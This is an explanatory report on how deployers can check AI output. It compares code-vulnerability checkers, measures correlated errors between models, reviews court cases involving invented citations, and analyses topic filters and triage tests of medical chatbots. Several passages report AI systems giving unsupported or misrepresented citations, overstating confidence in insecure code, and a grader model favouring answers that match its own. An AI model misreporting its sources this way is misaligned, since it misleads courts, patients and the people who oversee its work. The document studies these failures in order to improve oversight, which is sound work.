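Xu and colleagues compared scanners and language models on the same 800 short programs, half of them vulnerable. The false alarm rates and the last column are calculated from their counts. ICD is a rule-based detector included with the CyberSecEval security benchmark.

| Checker | Recall | False alarm rate | Vulnerable among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
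| None | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| CodeQL | 38% | 37% | 50% |
| ICD | 70% | 48% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet | 90% | 67% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88% | 62% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 76% | 27% |
| Small Qwen model trained for the task | 97% | 6% | 3% |

CodeQL did no better than chance here. GPT-5.5 caught far more of the vulnerable programs but also rejected three quarters of the sound ones. Using it as a filter would halve the share of vulnerable code. These models judged isolated snippets, whereas a reviewer with the whole project can check whether a suspected attack is possible.

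The smallest model, the Qwen judge, got the best result. It has about 0.6 billion weights, roughly a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-R1, yet it made far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5. This is an exception to the rule that judging takes as much competence as producing. However, the researchers had trained it on programs from the same collection as the test programs. On 142 programs that other models had written, its recall fell to 78 percent and its false alarm rate doubled to 12 percent. It still did much better than CodeQL, which caught a third of the vulnerable programs and flagged half of the sound ones. A small checker can therefore work well on a narrow, familiar range of errors if the deployer has labelled examples to train it on, but it would need new examples when the errors change.

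### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

The usual objection to having one model check another is that both learned from similar material and will make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

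The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

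Models make the same mistakes in code review, as they do in quizzes and forecasts. All eight models in the study by Yang, Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been about 0.05. The models' similar training may be the reason, or some flaws may be hard for any reviewer. Either way, a deployer cannot find these flaws by adding more models. The three best together found about 90 percent of the vulnerabilities, compared with 78 percent for Grok alone, but three independent reviewers with the same individual recall would have found almost 99 percent. All eight together found only one more vulnerability than the best four.

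So the objection is partly right. A second strong reviewer is useful, a third less so, and some flaws get past all of them.

A model may leave out a safeguard that it can write when prompted. Xu and colleagues gave six commercial models programming tasks that often lead to insecure code. When the prompt didn't mention security, 21.8 percent of the programs were safe. A general request for secure code raised the share to 84.3 percent, and a description of the weaknesses likely to arise in the task raised it to 95.4 percent. The small Qwen judge graded these programs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is far too large for its errors to explain.

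Looking for flaws without such a list worked less well. When four smaller models drafted code, checked it for weaknesses and revised it, the share of safe programs rose from 17.8 to 54.9 percent. The share was 91.2 percent when another model named the likely weaknesses before they started writing. This suggests that a deployer should tell a reviewing model which weaknesses matter in its product instead of asking only whether the code is secure.

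A model's confidence is a poor guide to which code needs review. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models estimate how likely their code was to be secure, then tested the code. For short, self-contained programs, code that failed despite an estimate of at least 80 percent made up 9 to 17 percent of all outputs in one comparison and 18 to 38 percent in another. For repairs to real projects, it made up 70 to 83 percent. The study counts code that does not work as insecure, which raises these figures, and its models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are small or old. Still, a filter that passed only high-confidence code would have let most of the bad repairs through.

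### The falling price of a competent check

Even if checking code takes as much competence as writing it, that may matter less as competent models get cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In code review, the price can fall faster. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, found 55.8 percent of the vulnerabilities that Yang, Yang and colleagues collected, at an estimated 74 cents per change. GPT-6 Luna found 55.5 percent for 2 cents.

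The best reviewers are improving too. GPT-6 Sol found 76.2 percent of the vulnerabilities for 60 cents, including 58 that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and it missed only four that the older model had found. These costs are estimates for a single pass by one model, so they are not directly comparable with the $15 to $25 for Anthropic's service. But cost is no longer a good reason to skip reviewing code that handles customers' data.

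Review by a strong model helps most when the deployer's upstream model is old. A company that still runs DeepSeek-R1 on its own computers could have GPT-6 Sol read every change for less than a dollar, if it is allowed to send the code outside the company. Like the hospital with the accurate checker, it should then ask why it doesn't have the better model write the code.

A deployer whose upstream model is new gains less. Epoch AI's figure describes the price of a fixed level of performance, but the models writing the code also keep improving, and their remaining errors tend to be harder to spot. GPT-6 Luna, the cheap reviewer, found at least nine in ten of the vulnerabilities that nearly all the other models found, but at most one in five of those that only a few others found. Each of the four best models caught about half of that harder group.

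Attackers can buy the same models. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* points out that code that withstands attacks from today's models may fail against next year's, and that an attacker may have a private model stronger than any the defender can use. A deployer therefore has to repeat the review on code already in use, even if it hasn't changed.

The volume of code is also growing, and Anthropic reported that its output per engineer had tripled in a year. A 13-fold fall in price would more than offset that growth, but people still have to deal with the findings. Code Review reported an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines. In the study by Yang, Yang and colleagues, a more thorough Anthropic tool raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 percentage points at about ten times the cost. The tool found six vulnerabilities that all eight models had missed, but each of the six reports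 that identified them contained more than a dozen findings.

Attacks and model reviews can find flaws faster than they get fixed. Models can write the repairs too, but when Siddiq and colleagues had older models repair insecure programs, few of the programs became secure and many stopped working. A deployer can hold back new code until someone has dealt with the findings. If the code is already in use, attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody repairs it or takes the program offline.

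## Checking citations

A deployer can test generated code by running and attacking it, but it cannot test legal or medical advice this way. A model can list sources for its advice, and each citation tells the checker where to look. Fully checking a citation means answering the five questions in this table, and the later ones generally take much more work.

| Question | What a checker needs | What it costs |
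|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A database of sources | A lookup, often free |
| Does it contain the quotation? | The full text | A text search, plus any subscription |
| Does it support the claim? | The full text and a reader who understands it | Reading time for every citation |
| Is it still valid? | Later sources that affect it | Usually a subscription to a tracking service |
| Did the author leave out a contrary source? | Everything the author could have cited | A new search of the whole subject |

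Example C is the legal brief that cites a real decision for something the court did not hold. Suppose the brief quotes a sentence from the dissent and presents it as the court's ruling.

### Does the source exist?

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court records. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) explains that developers can use it to check every citation in a brief at once. The service compares them with more than 18 million citations and flags those it cannot find.

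In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, federal judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled in February 2026 on a brief that had not had such a check. Of the 60 decisions it cited, 14 did not exist. The lawyer who filed it testified that he had put it through three rounds of review by AI programs, and admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. Failla did not believe his suggestion that the AI review had introduced the errors, and she found his account incoherent, so the case is poor evidence of how well those programs work. Two days after filing the brief, he received a list of the false citations from another defendant's lawyer. He later filed two more documents with false citations, and Failla entered judgment against his client.

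A lookup has to check that a case's name matches its location, as one of those later citations shows. The lawyer cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast* at a volume and page in the published reports of the federal appeals courts. That page exists, but it belongs to a criminal appeal. A search for the name turned up a real case between almost identically named parties, and the lawyer offered the search result as proof that his citation existed. The real case concerned credit reports and did not mention the New York consumer law he was arguing about.

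The database can also be wrong. *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first prominent case of a lawyer citing decisions that an AI model had invented, and the judge attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, both added the full text of that decision, with working links to its citations. They removed it within days. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same volume and page number.

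A lookup wrongly flags a real decision when the citation contains a typo or the decision is missing from the database. Someone therefore has to follow up each flag, but there are usually few, and a real decision can be found quickly in a second database. Example C passes because the decision is real and the brief cites it correctly.

### Does the source contain the quotation?

A program with the full text can search for the quoted words in a fraction of a second. It has to ignore differences in spacing and punctuation and allow for the brackets and ellipses that mark an author's changes. Those changes need a closer look, because replacing "not" with an ellipsis reverses the meaning.

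The program must search only the named source. When Failla demanded an explanation, the lawyer in *Flycatcher* sent her a quotation attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* that does not appear in that decision. Failla found the words through a Google search, in a law firm's online article about *Mata*. A checker that searched the whole web would have found them too and might have passed the quotation.

If a model corrects the quotations, someone still has to search for them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in Louisiana in which a law clerk noticed invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

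Example C passes again because the sentence appears word for word in the decision. A text search does not show that the judge who wrote it dissented.

### Does the source support the claim?

In January 2025 a Chicago jury awarded $24 million for two children with brain damage from lead paint. The housing authority that owned their apartment asked the court to overturn or reduce the award. Its lawyers relied on a decision called *Mack v. Anderson*, which one of them had taken from ChatGPT. The children's lawyers could not find it. There was a visible mismatch in the brief, which called *Mack* a Supreme Court decision but gave a location in the reports of the state's lower appeals court.

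The law firm apologised for this one citation, and its lead lawyer told the judge several times that only one case was at issue. The children's lawyers then examined the rest. According to the Circuit Court of Cook County in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), they listed fourteen places where the authority had cited real decisions that do not support its claims. The authority withdrew six of them. The motion for sanctions also listed a second invented case and about a dozen wrong citations and false quotations in two other filings.

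Several of the misused decisions concern *remittitur*, a judge's reduction of a jury's award. According to the brief, the court in *Barry v. Owens-Corning* approved a reduction because the award was excessive. But the Illinois Supreme Court declined to find the $12 million verdict excessive and wrote, "We will not vacate the award or order a remittitur." The brief also cited *Johnson v. Mers* as upholding the reduction of an award for pain and suffering, but there was no trial in that case, so there was no award to reduce.

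A lookup would have passed both citations. Checking that each source is on the right topic would probably have caught *Johnson*, but not *Barry*, which addresses exactly the right question but reaches the opposite conclusion. The court described the errors as fabricated holdings and made-up quotations that went well beyond any reasonable difference of interpretation, so any lawyer who read the decisions would have seen them. The firm blamed AI only for the two invented cases, and the order does not establish where the other errors came from.

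Example C fails at this point if the reader notices which judge wrote the sentence. A claim that goes further than the ruling is harder to spot because the reader has to decide how far the ruling extends, which is much of a lawyer's work in choosing a precedent.

Checking many citations also takes a lot of work. The housing authority's lead lawyer said that the brief cited more than 58 cases and that nobody expected him to check them all. In *Flycatcher*, according to The National Law Review (2026), the court ordered the offending lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered the false citations. The sum covered time spent investigating and trying to recover the cost of the investigation, at $575 an hour.

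Opposing lawyers do not report every faulty citation, either. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight citations in a company's motion that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or contained inaccurate quotations. It then waited for the other side's reply, in which the lawyers flagged one quotation. They may have noticed other problems and thought them not worth mentioning.

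### Is the source still valid?

A higher court can reverse a decision, and a later court can overrule it. The text of the old decision stays the same, so reading it won't reveal the change. Lawyers use a *citator*, a service that lists the later decisions that cite a case and marks those that weaken or overturn it. The established ones, Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, come with paid subscriptions. Free Law Project is building a free one and is testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

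Even the commercial services differ in what they record. UNC Law Library found that Shepard's listed 289 decisions citing *Mata v. Avianca*, while KeyCite listed 265. Readers also have to interpret any warning. A later court may have rejected one part of a decision but not the part the brief relies on, or it may have adopted an incompatible rule without mentioning the older case.

Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

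In medicine, journals retract papers and professional bodies revise their guidelines. A deployer can check for both automatically if it keeps lists of retractions and current guideline editions. A treatment can also fall out of favour gradually, as new trials accumulate, without anyone retracting the earlier trials.

Example C passes the citator check if no later court has disturbed the decision. This result is falsely reassuring, because the decision is still good law for a point that isn't in the brief.

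### Did the author leave out a contrary source?

The other checks start from a citation on the page. To find an omission, a checker has to search the subject again and judge which results matter, which repeats the research that the model was supposed to save. As with testing for security holes, the search can prove an omission but can't rule one out. One binding decision on the other side proves that the brief left something out, but a search that finds none may have used the wrong words.

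In Example C, the contrary source is the cited decision itself, because the majority rejected the dissenting judge's view. Similarly, a lawyer who corrected the description of *Barry* would find that the case supports the other side. Reading the cited cases carefully therefore exposes some omissions without extra research, but it cannot expose a contrary decision that the brief never mentions.

In court, the other side has every reason to look for such omissions. Failla noted in the fee ruling that courts depend on lawyers to point out their opponents' faulty citations. A patient who asks a chatbot about a treatment has no opponent to look for an omitted trial that showed the treatment didn't work.

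### Why the public count understates misuse

The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI models invented (hallucinations). It listed 1,870 cases on 11 August 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI.

The database does cover misuse. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors in American court cases and classed 53 percent as invented citations, 26 percent as misrepresentations of real cases and 20 percent as false quotations.

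These shares describe what courts catch. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. A false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and the judge connects it with AI.

Misused citations are less likely to meet all of these conditions. A nonexistent case suggests that a lawyer used AI, because few lawyers would make one up. But lawyers stretched precedents long before language models existed, so a misused decision can look like ordinary overstatement. In the Chicago case, the fourteen misuses were discovered after an invented decision had made the other side suspicious.

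Judges may also leave out real cases that a lawyer misdescribes when they count bad citations. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a federal court in New York fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes the ruling at length. The judge counted only cases that nobody could find by name, or that were not at the citation she gave and had nothing to do with her point. He did not count real cases on the right topic whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations "grossly misleading" and said they might deserve sanctions.

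If more lawyers use lookup services, fewer invented cases will reach the courts. Misused real cases will then be harder to spot, because people now find many of them by noticing the invented ones. The number of bad citations found could therefore fall while the misuse continues.

### Automatic support checkers

The proportions are very different when someone checks every citation, not just those a court complains about. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required them to search the web and write a report with links to their sources. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked, and 81 to 96 percent of the cited pages were about the right topic. But the cited page supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

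The researchers produced these figures with an automatic support checker. Such tools generally work in three steps:

1. A program splits the answer into separate claims and matches each one with its citation.
2. It fetches the source and, if the source is long, picks out the passages most likely to bear on the claim.
3. A language model reads the claim and the passages, and decides whether they support it.

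The true share of supported claims may be higher than the 39 to 77 percent that Onweller and colleagues measured. They split reports into sentences and assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the others were wrongly counted as unsupported. The judging model also had to fail any claim for which its verdict was uncertain.

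Longer research made the citations worse. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 use its search tools up to 150 times instead of twice, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a deployer that checked only that would have missed the decline. Both models are now several releases old, and the newest ones may handle long searches better.

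*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how a checker finds its passages. Three OpenAI models read reports of 97 medical trials and filled in a standard form on whether each trial's design could have biased its results. The checker cut each report into overlapping pieces of 1,400 characters. For each answer on the form, it ranked the pieces by the words they shared with the question, the answer and the model's explanation, giving rare words more weight. GPT-5 then read the top five pieces and gave a verdict of supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. It also had to quote the words on which it based the verdict, so that a person could confirm it quickly.

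The models' broad conclusions matched human reviewers' judgments 90 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the section of the form. Yet the checker found support for only 60 to 65 percent of their answers. The word search may have missed some supporting passages in the report. An answer that the report gives no information on some point is also hard to support with a quotation. The models may have correctly inferred other answers from what the report leaves out. A deployer that blocked every unsupported answer would therefore lose many correct ones.

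Few studies have directly measured how often support checkers are right. Onweller and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this task scored about 80 percent on a measure that averages its performance on supported and unsupported claims. That model is several years old, and current ones probably do better. But people also disagree about what counts as support. The same paper cites a comparison across 14 benchmarks in which such ambiguities substantially changed how the checkers ranked.

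Suppose that a report has 100 citations, 40 of which do not support their claims, and that a checker judges 80 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 32 of the 40 bad citations and 12 of the 60 good ones, which leaves a person with 44 to read instead of 100. Of the 56 that pass, 8 are bad. That error rate of one in seven is much lower than the original 40 percent, but still too high for a legal brief.

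Example C is difficult for this kind of checker because of how it selects passages. The word "dissenting" usually appears at the top of the judge's opinion, perhaps ten pages before the quoted sentence. The search gives the judging model the passage containing that sentence, which matches the claim almost perfectly but doesn't show that the court rejected that view. *Barry* should be easier because the decisive sentence contains "remittitur" and directly contradicts the brief.

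A deployer can avoid the problem with the dissent by giving the judging model the whole decision, which today's models can read at once. The deployer can also ask more specific questions than whether the source supports the claim, such as who wrote the passage, what the court decided, and whether the claim goes further than the decision. The checker then needs to understand how courts reason and to read law about as well as the model that wrote the brief, though it doesn't have to be a person. Its advantage over that model is having the text of the decision and only one question to answer about it.

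### Medical sources

SourceCheckup (2025), one of the support checkers made for medicine, tests whether the sources a model cites back up its medical statements. As *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the results, a working link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

Human experts have since examined a newer model. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o 61 questions in December 2024 and asked ChatGPT-5.6 Luna the same questions in August 2026, requesting references after each answer. Two reviewers then compared every source with the claims it was cited to support.

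The sources had become much better. In 2024, 77 percent were guidelines, journals, government agencies and similar sources, and in 2026, 97 percent were. The share that fully supported their claims rose less, from 80 to 86 percent, and chance could just about explain that difference. In 2026 another 11 percent gave partial support, and 6 sources, or 2.6 percent, gave none. A filter that accepted only reputable publishers would have passed nearly all the 2026 sources, including most of those that did not fully support their claims.

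These results look better than those from the web research agents, but the two studies are hard to compare. Ekenci and Altan asked common questions about one disease and counted sources, while Onweller and colleagues asked questions that required information from many places and counted claims. ChatGPT also gave its references only after it had answered, so they may show that a claim is true without being the model's source for it.

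### Correct citations and wrong advice

In the same study, 57 of the 61 answers in 2026 were fully accurate. The other four were still misleading, mostly because they oversimplified how doctors stage the cancer and choose treatment. One described radiotherapy as useful for more patients than current guidelines recommend, a claim that an older source could support word for word.

A source can also be sound and current but wrong for the person asking. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's adequacy for the user's situation and for what they intend to do as a separate question. In Example B, the model could cite the manufacturer's current leaflet and quote its standard adult dose exactly, but the advice would still be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. A checker searching for contrary sources would find the reduced dose only if they knew about the kidneys.

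Other errors come from combining sources. One trial may show that drug A is safe for people with kidney disease, and another may show the same for drug B. If a model cites both and concludes that a patient with kidney disease can take the two drugs together, each citation is correct, but neither trial tested the combination. A legal brief can make the same mistake by combining a rule from one decision with an exception from another that interprets a different statute.

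Checkers that start from citations also skip every sentence without one. A deployer can require a citation for each sentence, but this works badly for conclusions. Published sources don't cover what a particular patient should take or which argument will help a particular client, so the checker will either flag the conclusion every time or accept a source that is merely on the same subject.

An omission may do as much harm as a false statement. In the tests that Hicks cites, models writing legal briefs sometimes needlessly conceded points or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A citation checker would not catch either problem. Hicks's remedy is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

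## Restricting the model to a narrow role in medicine and law

The checks described so far look for errors in a finished answer. A deployer can also decide in advance which answers the model may give. For example, a bank can have its chatbot refuse questions about medicines, and a hospital can open its dosing assistant only to pharmacists. Limiting a model to certain users, tasks, inputs or forms of output in one field is called *domain-restricted deployment*.

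Restricting the model's role removes cases in which nobody could have detected an error, but it does not help detect errors in the answers the model still gives. A chatbot that refuses every dosing question never makes the mistake in Example B, where the model gives the standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys, but it never gives a correct dose either. As a dose checker, it has 100 percent recall and a 100 percent false alarm rate. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on what the refusals prevent and where people go for an answer instead.

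### Four restrictions applied to one dose

Suppose the drug in Example B is metformin, a common diabetes medicine that leaves the body through the kidneys. Doctors judge kidney function by a filtration rate estimated from a blood test. The rate is around 100 in a healthy young adult. Under the American label, patients can take up to 2,550 milligrams a day in ordinary tablets, but anyone whose rate is below 30 should not take the drug. The patient's rate is 25, and the model recommends 1,000 milligrams twice a day, a normal dose for someone with healthy kidneys.

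The deployer can restrict who uses the system. A pharmacist is much more likely than a patient to ask for the kidney result before acting on the answer. But the answer is still wrong, and the restriction relies on the user to catch the mistake, which even a pharmacist may miss. The deployer also has to verify that users are pharmacists, because a patient could tick a box claiming to be one.

Restricting the system's tasks is more drastic. The system might refuse all questions about doses, or it might only renew a dose that a doctor has already set. Allowing renewals keeps the system more useful and still stops the model from inventing a dose. But a doctor may have prescribed 1,000 milligrams twice a day when the patient's kidney filtration rate was 70, and that dose may be too high if the kidneys have declined since.

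A third restriction is to require certain information before the system answers. If it must have a kidney test from the past few months before discussing metformin, a program can compare the patient's result of 25 with the label's minimum of 30 and block the answer. The program needs no language model, and the only pharmacology it needs is a table that an expert filled in once. Of the four restrictions, only this one makes the error in Example B easy to detect. It fails if the test is out of date or belongs to somebody else, or if the deciding fact is something the deployer didn't think to require. For example, the deployer might not require information about upcoming scans, but some patients have to stop metformin around the time of a scan that uses iodine dye.

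Finally, the deployer can restrict the form of the output. The simplest restriction is a maximum dose. A limit of 2,550 milligrams a day blocks the output if the model writes 10,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, but it allows 1,000 milligrams twice a day. Hospitals have good reasons to use such limits, since tenfold errors can kill, but a limit that is the same for everyone cannot catch a dose that is wrong only for this patient. The deployer could also allow just two outputs, "renew" and "refer to a doctor". That makes the system's decisions easy to count and compare with a doctor's, but "renew" would be as wrong here as a full sentence recommending the same dose.

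### Topic filters

A deployer can enforce a restriction on tasks with a *topic filter*, a classifier like the output filter for slurs. It is trained to recognise medical questions and usually runs on the question instead of the answer. A blocked question never reaches the upstream model, and the user gets a fixed reply, perhaps with a pharmacist's telephone number. Many deployers also instruct the model to stay on the subject, and run a second classifier on the answer in case a harmless-looking question has produced medical advice.

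Recognising a medical question is far easier than judging the answer. "How much metformin should I take?" is a medical question whoever asks it, and the people who label the filter's training examples don't need to know the right dose. The earlier argument that a good checker could replace the model does not apply here, because knowing that a question is medical does not help answer it.

Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 200 ask for medical advice, and the model gets 5 percent of those wrong. Without a filter, users receive 10 wrong medical answers a day. A filter that catches 95 percent of the medical questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the other messages lets 10 medical questions through, so users receive a wrong medical answer about every two days. The filter also blocks 190 medical questions, about 180 of which the model would have answered correctly,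 and 98 messages that had nothing to do with medicine. The model still answers 5 percent of the medical questions that get through incorrectly.

Some questions get through because nothing in them looks medical. A user asks a recipe website's chatbot for a soup with less salt, and the model suggests a salt substitute. Many salt substitutes are mainly potassium chloride, and failing kidneys have trouble removing potassium, so the suggestion could be dangerous for the patient in Example B. Other questions are medical only in context, and a filter that reads one message at a time can't recognize "And if I'm eighty?" as one of them. The deployer also has to decide whether to forbid "What does metformin do?" or only "Should I stop taking it?"

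Irrelevant details can also change whether a safeguard reacts. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is supposed to show a crisis-line notice to users at high risk of suicide. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 224 messages based on seven descriptions of suicidal thoughts. The notice appeared for 41 of them. In one scenario, where the person had identified a method, the notice appeared for all 16 versions without laboratory values and vital signs and for none of the 16 that included them. The results don't show what triggers the notice, but a deployer that tried only the versions without this information would have concluded that the safeguard always worked.

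A deployer can't rely on the underlying model to decline questions on its own. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, five popular chatbots refused only two of 250 health questions designed to draw out bad advice.

### Open questions and closed ones

Those 250 answers come from a study in BMJ Open by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who questioned Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the answers, calling an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6 percent of the answers were problematic, including 19.6 percent that were highly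 problematic.

About 7 percent of answers to closed questions, which asked for one of a set of predefined responses, were highly problematic, compared with 32 percent of answers to open questions, which usually asked for a list. This seems to favour restricting the form of the output, but the open and closed questions also differed in content, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the form from the difficulty of the content. A list also gives a chatbot more chances to include something harmful.

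The researchers acknowledge that their leading questions may have overstated how often ordinary users get bad answers, and the chatbots are now nearly two years old. The differences between subjects are perhaps more useful to a deployer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. A company that banned the subjects that sound most serious would ban cancer and allow nutrition, even though the chatbots in this study did better on cancer.

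### What patients leave out

Requiring information is only useful if the system gets it, and patients often don't know what matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each a description of a patient to play. They had to choose one of five next steps, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet searches. Three doctors had agreed on the right step for each of the ten scenarios.

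People chose the right next step 43 percent of the time, and those with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The models chose correctly 56 percent of the time when given the full description directly.

The gap was much wider for naming a relevant condition. The models named one in 95 percent of cases when they had the whole description. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, and the participants then included one in their final answer less than 35 percent of the time. So some information was lost when participants described the case to the model, and more was lost between the model's replies and the participants' final answers. The control group did better than the people with chatbots.

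Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Two participants playing a patient with bleeding around the brain sent very similar messages. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

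According to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. That is a fair point about GPT-4o, and newer models may ask better questions. But a participant who does not know that a symptom matters will still leave it out unless asked. A deployer can put the essential questions in a required form instead of relying on the model to ask them. For the patient in Example B, the system also needs the test result itself, because kidney disease often causes no symptoms until it is advanced and a form might miss it.

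### Emergencies within a system built for health

ChatGPT Health is a narrower product than ChatGPT. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judges urgency. Their main test used 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. In 52 percent of its answers about emergencies, it chose an option less urgent than going to the emergency department now.

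That figure comes from 64 answers about two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The researchers also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs. Half of the descriptions of each case included test results and vital signs.

| Emergency | Test results included | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Yes | 13 of 16 |
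| Asthma attack | No | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Yes | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | No | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | Half of them | 0 of 128 |

Across all six emergencies, the rate is 17 percent. The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. It still shows that a product can handle every obvious emergency and fail on one where the danger lies in how the illness will develop. A deployer would find this kind of error the hardest to spot.

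Test results did not keep ChatGPT Health from misjudging the urgency of the ketoacidosis case. In one answer it correctly wrote that the values were most consistent with early or mild ketoacidosis, but it called the patient's stable condition reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. If the blood test is required, the deployer can use the result for its own check and send every patient above a set ketone level to the emergency department, whatever the model recommends.

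Test results helped ChatGPT Health a great deal with minor problems. When patients could safely stay at home, it recognised this in 66 percent of answers if the description included test results and in 5 percent if it did not. Nearly all the other answers sent patients to a doctor unnecessarily, which leaves fewer appointments for others.

OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. The prompts told the system to use only the information in the message, forbade clarifying questions and required a single-letter verdict. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much these restrictions mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. At least two of the models were newer than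 the one behind ChatGPT Health.

With the original prompt, 17 percent of the models' answers about asthma and ketoacidosis were not urgent enough. This rose to 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the descriptions as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, but it was 21 percent when the models answered the same rewritten descriptions with a single letter. All the prose answers graded as not urgent enough recommended seeing a doctor soon. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The two models that graded the prose usually counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours", but a doctor who reviewed a sample thought such advice was safe.

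OpenAI's objection has some merit, although Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Three fifths of all prose answers depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report, and a one-message test cannot show what would have happened next. The doctor also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 answers behind the 52 percent.

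Restricting the form of a model's answer can change its advice. In a separate asthma case, which language models drafted under a doctor's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to answer with a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's emergency recommendations fell from 25 to none. Two Claude models were right every time in both forms. A system allowed to output only "renew" or "refer" therefore needs testing in that form, since good results from the same model in free conversation may not carry over.

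### Utah's prescription renewals

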